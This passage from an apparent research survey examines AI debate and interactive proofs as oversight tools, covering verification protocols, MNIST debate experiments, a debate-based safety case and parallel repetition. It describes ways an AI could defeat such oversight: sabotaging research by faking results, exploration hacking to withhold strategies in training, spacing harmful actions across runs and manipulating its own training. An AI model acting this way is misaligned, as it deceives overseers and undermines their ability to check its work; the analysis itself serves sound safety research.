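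The protocol needs no cryptography and resists unlimited liars, as long as the prover can't store notes somewhere that survives the rewinding. It still requires a robust computation, though only on the input in question. The protocols compare as follows, leaving out logarithmic factors and those for the desired reliability, the hash length and the length of a question:

| Protocol | Soundness | Rounds | Verifier's time | Questions to the black box |
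|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, no question depends on an earlier answer | statistical | D | εℓD + 1/ε + n | 1/ε |
| Robust, d levels of questions | statistical | dD | d(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | d/ε |
| Robust, with Kilian's protocol | computational | constant | 1/ε + n | 1/ε |
| Low-degree black box | computational | log n | n | 1 |
| Robust, with rewinding | statistical, if rewinding erases the prover's memory | log of the circuit size | 1/ε + n | 1/ε |

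The verifier's time in the last row excludes a one-time step in which the verifier reads the whole circuit. The time this step takes is spread over all later uses of the same circuit.

Guan and colleagues tested the rewinding protocol on circuits with between 256 and about 67 million calls to a black box. In place of a person, they used a small image classifier that guesses a handwritten digit from six of its pixels, modelled on the judge in an experiment from the 2018 debate paper. The verifier made a median of about 76 calls for an error of at most 2⁻⁴⁰. It became faster than running the circuit directly once the circuit had about seven million calls, and took an eighth of the time on the largest circuit. At 5% robustness, that error would require 541 spot checks, so the test circuits were probably much more robust than that. The experiment shows that the method runs at a useful speed,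 but leaves open whether real tasks for human judges are robust.

In a second test, they replaced the commitments in Flock, an existing hash-based proof system, with rewinding, which made the prover 1.8 to 2.1 times faster. They also see a safety reason to avoid cryptographic assumptions, since AI systems may help overturn them. They cite AI-discovered results, still under review, that, if correct, would weaken elliptic-curve cryptography and refute a well-known conjecture about how hard it is to solve logical formulas. Neither result is an attack on a hash function.

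### The case against debate

Chen and colleagues object that debate requires two AI models with equal abilities, one of which is truthful. Two copies of one model would have equal abilities, but one may still have a harder task than the other, as in the debate about the factors of N.

The condition about truthfulness is more serious. Debate researchers expect training to produce an honest debater, but as Chen and colleagues point out, this depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which may not be true in a particular case. If training fails and neither debater exposes the other's errors, the judge may accept a false answer. A single-prover protocol fails more safely because a dishonest or incompetent AI can't convince the verifier, except with small probability. The worst likely outcome is that people get no usable answer.

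This protection requires stronger assumptions than debate does. When everyone gives the same answer to the same question, doubly-efficient debate needs one human answer and works even if the result depends on every step. Chen and colleagues have no opponent to find the one false step, so they need either a robust computation or a black box unlike a person. Both approaches require a program that someone has written down and the AI can run in full, so neither covers the long recursive arguments that debate was first proposed for. Chen and colleagues list as an open problem how to verify tasks when the verifier doesn't have a description of the computation.

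### Signed answers

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) gets around the impossibility theorem without requiring an honest opponent or a robust computation. Each answer from the black box comes with a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The prover collects signed answers to all the program's questions and gives a succinct argument that they lead to the claimed result. The liar who reversed one answer out of 1,000 would now have to forge a signature, so the limit on the prover's computing power protects the verifier again.

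They were looking for a way to keep the prover's data secret, which was also why cryptographers first turned to arguments in the 1980s. Suppose a company claims that an AI system has designed a molecule that passes certain laboratory tests, but wants to keep the structure secret. The verifier has to ask about the molecule to distinguish a real result from an invented one, and asking reveals the structure. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız prove that some claims about a random black box have no protocol that hides the witness, even if the verifier can work as long as the original computation or longer. The same is true of debate. With signed answers, the verifier doesn't have to ask about the molecule, and the proof can hide it completely.

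The verifier has to trust the signer to sign only genuine answers and to keep the key safe. Trusted hardware could be the signer for a database, and the laboratory could be the signer for a laboratory test. If the black box is a person, that person has to answer every question in the computation and sign each answer. The protocol saves the verifier time, but it doesn't reduce the human judgment needed unless people can reuse the signed answers.

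## What would have to be hard for an AI debater

A cryptographer can make cheating infeasible by choosing a longer hash, which adds little work for the honest prover. Debate also relies on lying being difficult, but its designer can't make lying harder by increasing a similar parameter.

### A comparison instead of a hard problem

Collision resistance is an assumption about one task, and it doesn't depend on what the prover is lying about or how clever the verifier is. The central claim of Irving and colleagues, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, compares two tasks whose difficulty can change with the topic, the rules and the judge. Where the claim holds, they hope that debaters will do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can, and that self-play training will approach this state and stay there. They also hope the trained systems will be about as capable as systems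 trained without safety measures.

An informal game shows why the claim might hold. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog, but the judge can't see it. The players may say anything about the photograph, but each can reveal only one pixel. Alice says truthfully that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, says the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. They continue until they disagree about a single pixel and Bob has no plausible reply left. Alice then reveals that pixel. Irving and colleagues found that lying was extremely difficult when the players knew how to play, though they ran no formal experiment.

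Bob struggles because a false description of one part of a picture conflicts with other parts. The debate about the factors of N has no such conflict, because Alice only says that each interval contains no factor, and these claims are consistent with one another.

People also tend to accept an argument if they already believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. If the judge already believes Alice's lie, Bob may need a long argument to refute it, while Alice hardly has to defend it. Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote of several judges, or finding out which questions people judge badly. They also propose asking for the judge's opinion at several points, because if each new statement still reverses that opinion near the end, the debate isn't working.

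Two copies of one model have equal abilities, but their tasks can still differ in difficulty, as in the debate about N. Irving and colleagues also suggest letting each debater see the other's earlier activations, the numbers a neural network computes while producing its output. They expect this to make intentional lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. This access would help less against an obfuscated argument, because Alice's activations can't reveal a flaw she hasn't located herself.

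The protocols rely on different things to protect the verifier:

| Protocol | What stops a false claim | What the designer can raise |
|---|---|---|
| Kilian's protocol | finding a collision is infeasible | hash length |
| Debate (2018) | lying is harder than refuting a lie | no known setting |
| Doubly-efficient debate | the critic can run the whole program | number of debates, if people's answers vary |
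| Prover-estimator debate | the critic has somewhat more computation than the prover | the critic's computation |
| Debate with randomly chosen sub-claims (2026) | random choices eventually reach a false sub-claim | number of debates |
| Kilian's protocol with human answers | collisions are infeasible, and a few wrong answers can't change the result | hash length and number of spot checks |

An assumption for debate that resembled collision resistance would have to concern a task that every successful liar must complete and no honest debater faces. Keeping a false story consistent, as in the game with the photograph, is a natural candidate. A designer would also need to know how quickly this gets harder as the opponent asks more questions, but the 2018 paper gives no estimate.

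### Experiments on lying and refuting

Irving and colleagues measured how often a liar wins in one simple game, using MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. Two debaters see an image and name different digits, one of them correct. They then take turns revealing pixels to a judge that can't see the image. They can reveal only pixels that aren't black, and can't fake them. The judge is a small neural network trained beforehand to recognise digits from a few random pixels.

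The debaters were search programs, not trained models. Before each move, they explored 10,000 possible continuations and could consult the judge freely, so both sides had the same abundant computation. In one version, the liar had to name a false digit at the start and won only if the judge preferred it to the true one. In the other, the liar won if the judge chose any wrong digit. Averaged over who moved first, the results were:

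| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest side wins, lie not fixed | Honest side wins, lie fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Making the liar commit to one falsehood helped the honest side far more than two extra pixels did. With four pixels and no such commitment, the honest side won 51.0% of games when it moved first and 68.4% when it moved second. The commitment narrowed this gap from 17 points to about 3.

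When the lie was fixed in advance, the liar's success rate fell from 14.8% with four pixels to 11.1% with six. By comparison, adding two bits to a hash's length cuts the bound on the probability of finding a collision to a quarter. Two settings are too few to establish a trend, and the experiment used a different judge for each. A designer who kept adding pixels would also eventually show the judge the whole image, leaving nothing to debate.

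Most successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. For example, a liar could often pass off a 5 as an 8, probably because the rules prevented the honest debater from showing a black pixel where an 8 would have a white one. Equal computation doesn't help an honest debater if the rules exclude the evidence needed to refute the lie.

Later experiments used written questions. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) cites three papers from 2023 and 2024 in which debate made human or AI judges more accurate. In one of them, Arnesen, Rein and Michael used self-play to train language models to win debates. The sketch also cites exceptions from 2022 and 2024, where the debates were shorter or the debaters had less of an information advantage over the judge. The AI models in all these experiments are now at least two years old.

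These experiments support the idea that an informed opponent can help a judge, but they don't establish how the effort needed to refute a lie grows as questions become harder. According to Buhl and colleagues, most of the experiments used the same reading-comprehension dataset and broke arguments down very little, so they hardly tested the long recursive debates in which obfuscation is a danger. As of 2025, it was still unclear whether AI debaters would produce obfuscated arguments at all.

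Other researchers train a single prover to convince a fixed verifier. Chen and colleagues describe self-proving models, which Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum introduced in 2024. These models answer a question and then use an interactive proof to show that the answer is correct. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* places Hammond and Adam-Day's 2025 work on neural interactive proofs in the same line of research.

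In a self-proving model, the verifier's guarantee against wrong answers doesn't depend on training. Training only affects how often the model can prove its correct answers, averaged over the questions it is likely to receive. These models don't need lying to be harder than refuting a lie, so they don't test whether it is. They are mainly meant for computations that already have interactive proofs, and human judgment has no such proof.

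### What training would have to achieve

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for a slightly superhuman AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by faking results. The agent runs for perhaps 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection and sends back something like a research paper. The operators then reset the datacentre.

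The developer would have to defend these claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to the best possible play.
2. At that point, the agent gives wrong answers in only a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps this share from growing.
4. The remaining errors can't cause unacceptable harm.

The first claim requires good play to be computationally feasible. Buhl and colleagues ask for a proof that Bob needs at most a polynomial factor more computation than Alice. Even with such a proof, training might not find the right strategies. As evidence that it could, they cite fast algorithms for small games whose strategies fit in a table, but debate is not such a game.

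A model could also hold back on purpose. In exploration hacking, it avoids certain strategies during training so that training can't reinforce them. For example, it might never use a strong counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. If the critic does this, the judge may accept a lie.

Developers would therefore need evidence that the models aren't passing up large rewards. One idea is to keep training Bob while Alice stays fixed. If her reward fell sharply, he would have found strong replies that earlier training had missed. Another is to let a trusted model try many answers and estimate how much reward a thorough search should find. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to obtain reliable evidence of this kind, which they call a major gap.

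Honest behaviour might not last either. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest and then, with no lies to respond to, lose the ability to expose them. One debater then starts lying again and wins for a while. Training against a collection of earlier opponents sometimes prevents such cycles, but isn't guaranteed to.

The sketch also assumes limits on the agent's abilities. Buhl and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that a slightly superhuman agent can't use its knowledge of how training will change it to manipulate that training. This plays a role similar to a hardness assumption, but it becomes less plausible as the agent improves. A cryptographer can choose a longer hash when computers get faster, but a developer who builds a more capable agent has no similar adjustment and must find new evidence.

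For the second claim, human answers and the model that imitates human judges during training both have to be reliable on average. Averaging should cancel out random mistakes but won't remove shared biases. The sketch uses prover-estimator debate, which has no cross-examination, so a debater could again use a word in different senses in different sub-claims. It also needs stable arguments, but Buhl and colleagues left the space for evidence of stability blank.

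The fourth claim allows for some errors. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in each run, 0.1% of them are harmful, and successful sabotage requires five harmful actions in one run. If the errors are independent, about 0.4% of runs will contain at least five. But an agent could take five harmful actions in every fifth run and none in the others, without raising the average. Resetting the datacentre is meant to prevent such planning, but Buhl and colleagues note that separate runs might still coordinate because they use the same underlying system. They conclude that current techniques can't support a strong safety argument of this kind.

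As an extra safeguard, a version of the model trained to check papers would debate each finished paper n times. The company would use the paper only if it was judged true every time.

### How parallel repetition can fail

If a debate accepted a false paper half the time and the results were independent, twenty debates would reduce the risk to about one in a million. Repeating a proof with statistical soundness does reduce its error at this rate, from ε to εᵏ after k repetitions, whether the verifier runs them one after another or in parallel. The error of an argument also falls when it is repeated one run after another. Running the repetitions in parallel takes fewer rounds of conversation, but it may not reduce the error at all.

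In 1997, Bellare, Impagliazzo and Naor, in *Does parallel repetition reduce the error in computationally sound protocols?*, constructed arguments with four messages for which this happens. Slides by Haitner (2009) explain the idea with safes, which stand for cryptographic commitments:

1. The verifier locks a random bit in a safe and gives the safe to the prover.
2. The prover locks a bit in another safe and gives it to the verifier.
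3. The verifier opens the first safe.
4. The prover opens the second one. The verifier accepts if the two bits are equal.

The prover has to choose a bit before seeing the verifier's bit, so it wins half the time. It may not return the verifier's commitment as its own, and the commitment scheme must prevent it from making a new commitment to a related bit. Pietrzak and Wikström (2012), in *Parallel Repetition of Computationally Sound Protocols Revisited*, turn such a game into an argument for a real claim by letting the prover choose between the game and an ordinary argument. An honest prover can prove its claim, while a liar can try to win the game.

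Suppose the liar faces two verifiers at once. It gives each verifier the other's safe. When the verifiers open their safes, the liar learns how to open both. Each verifier then compares the same two bits, so either both accept or both reject. The liar therefore still wins both games half the time, whereas it would win two independent games only a quarter of the time.

The same trick works for any chosen number k of verifiers. Each verifier asks for k − 1 safes and accepts if their bits and its own contain an even number of ones. The liar gives every verifier the safes of all the others, so they all check the same k bits and reach the same verdict.

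This is possible because the liar's computing power is limited. A liar with unlimited computing power could work out what was in a safe and win even a single game every time, so the game would have no statistical soundness. A limited liar can't open the safes, but when several games run at once, the verifiers open them for it. When the games are played one after another, a bit from an earlier game is useless because the next verifier chooses a new one.

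Bellare and colleagues' messages grow longer as k increases, so it was unclear whether one protocol could resist every number of repetitions. Pietrzak and Wikström built an eight-round protocol that replaces the long message with a hash. A single run has an error of 3/4, and no polynomial number of parallel runs brings the error below 1/17. Their protocol relies on Barak and Goldreich's universal arguments, a version of Kilian's protocol.

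In another example, repeating the game in parallel makes the error worse. All the verifiers share a decryption key. Each sends the prover an encrypted random bit and agrees to decrypt one message of the prover's choice, other than the one it sent. The prover then has to name the bit. A lying prover can do little better than guess against one verifier, but against two at once it can ask each to decrypt the other's message and almost always win both games. Playing the games one after another reduces the error as expected.

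### When parallel repetition works

Bellare and colleagues also proved that parallel repetition reduces the error exponentially for every argument with at most three messages. Håstad, Pass, Pietrzak and Wikström later proved the same for public-coin arguments, in which the verifier sends only random values. *Parallel Repetition for Post-Quantum Arguments* (2025) extends the public-coin result to liars with quantum computers. Kilian's protocol is public-coin, so repeating it in parallel reduces its error exponentially.

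The proofs turn a liar that wins many conversations at once into one that wins a single conversation. This requires imitating the verifier's later messages, which is easy if the messages are random but may be infeasible if they depend on a secret, such as the contents of a safe.

Designers can get around this by changing the protocol so that the verifier can stop at a random point and accept, as Haitner (2009) does in *A Parallel Repetition Theorem for Any Interactive Argument*. This slightly increases the error of a single run but ensures that parallel repetition reduces the error. For a four-round argument with an error of one half, though, his analysis requires about 20,000 copies to reach 2⁻⁴⁰, while 40 would be enough if the copies were independent.

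Chung and Liu's alternative uses homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data. The verifier encrypts its messages, and the honest prover computes its replies from these without decrypting them. A security proof can then replace a secret message with an encrypted zero, and a dishonest prover with limited computing power won't notice the difference. Brakerski, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Tight Post-Quantum Parallel Repetition for Private-Coin Arguments* that the error of k encrypted copies falls to εᵏ plus a negligible amount, even against quantum computers.

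Their theorem also covers a verifier who accepts if enough copies succeed, which would suit an honest AI that occasionally makes mistakes. If a liar wins one copy half the time, its chance of winning at least 80 out of 100 is less than one in a billion. To use this method in a debate, the debaters would have to run their models on encrypted text, which would be extremely slow.

### Which repeated debates could be affected

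None of these theorems is about debate, so applying them to it is only an inference. That inference depends mainly on whether the debate protocol has statistical soundness and whether the judge or the honest debater keeps secrets.

Doubly-efficient debate and the 2026 protocol with randomly chosen sub-claims should be safe to run in parallel. Here the judge and an honest Bob count as a single verifier facing Alice. The soundness is statistical, so the result for ordinary proofs applies as long as Bob makes fresh random choices in every debate. Adding a hash tree makes the soundness computational. Chung and Liu's result probably covers this case too, because it applies to verifiers whose messages are easy to imitate, and an honest Bob can still work out his replies from the program and the conversation.

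Debates in which Bob keeps a secret are a greater concern. One proposed test for obfuscated arguments has him multiply two primes and ask a copy of Alice about the factors. If he reveals the factors in one debate while another is still running, Alice may be able to use them in the other. Running the debates one after another and restoring the models to a saved state each time would remove this risk.

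The theorem for prover-estimator debate gives Bob a strategy that works against one particular Alice in a single debate. If Alice plays many debates at once, her choices in one can depend on Bob's estimates in the others, so he would need estimates that work against her combined strategy.

The repeated checks in the safety case have a simpler weakness, which Pietrzak and Wikström illustrate with an example that involves no conversation. In it, a verifier accepts a false claim whenever a random number chosen at the start has a certain value. If every repetition uses the same number, repeating the check doesn't lower the chance of accepting a false claim, even when the runs happen one after another.

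A bias shared by the human judges would have the same effect. Suppose a debate accepts 10% of false papers. If the errors were independent, ten debates would all accept one false paper in ten billion. But if a bias shared by every judge made them accept 5% of false papers, no number of debates would bring the error rate below 5%. Adding judges who don't share the bias would help more than adding debates.
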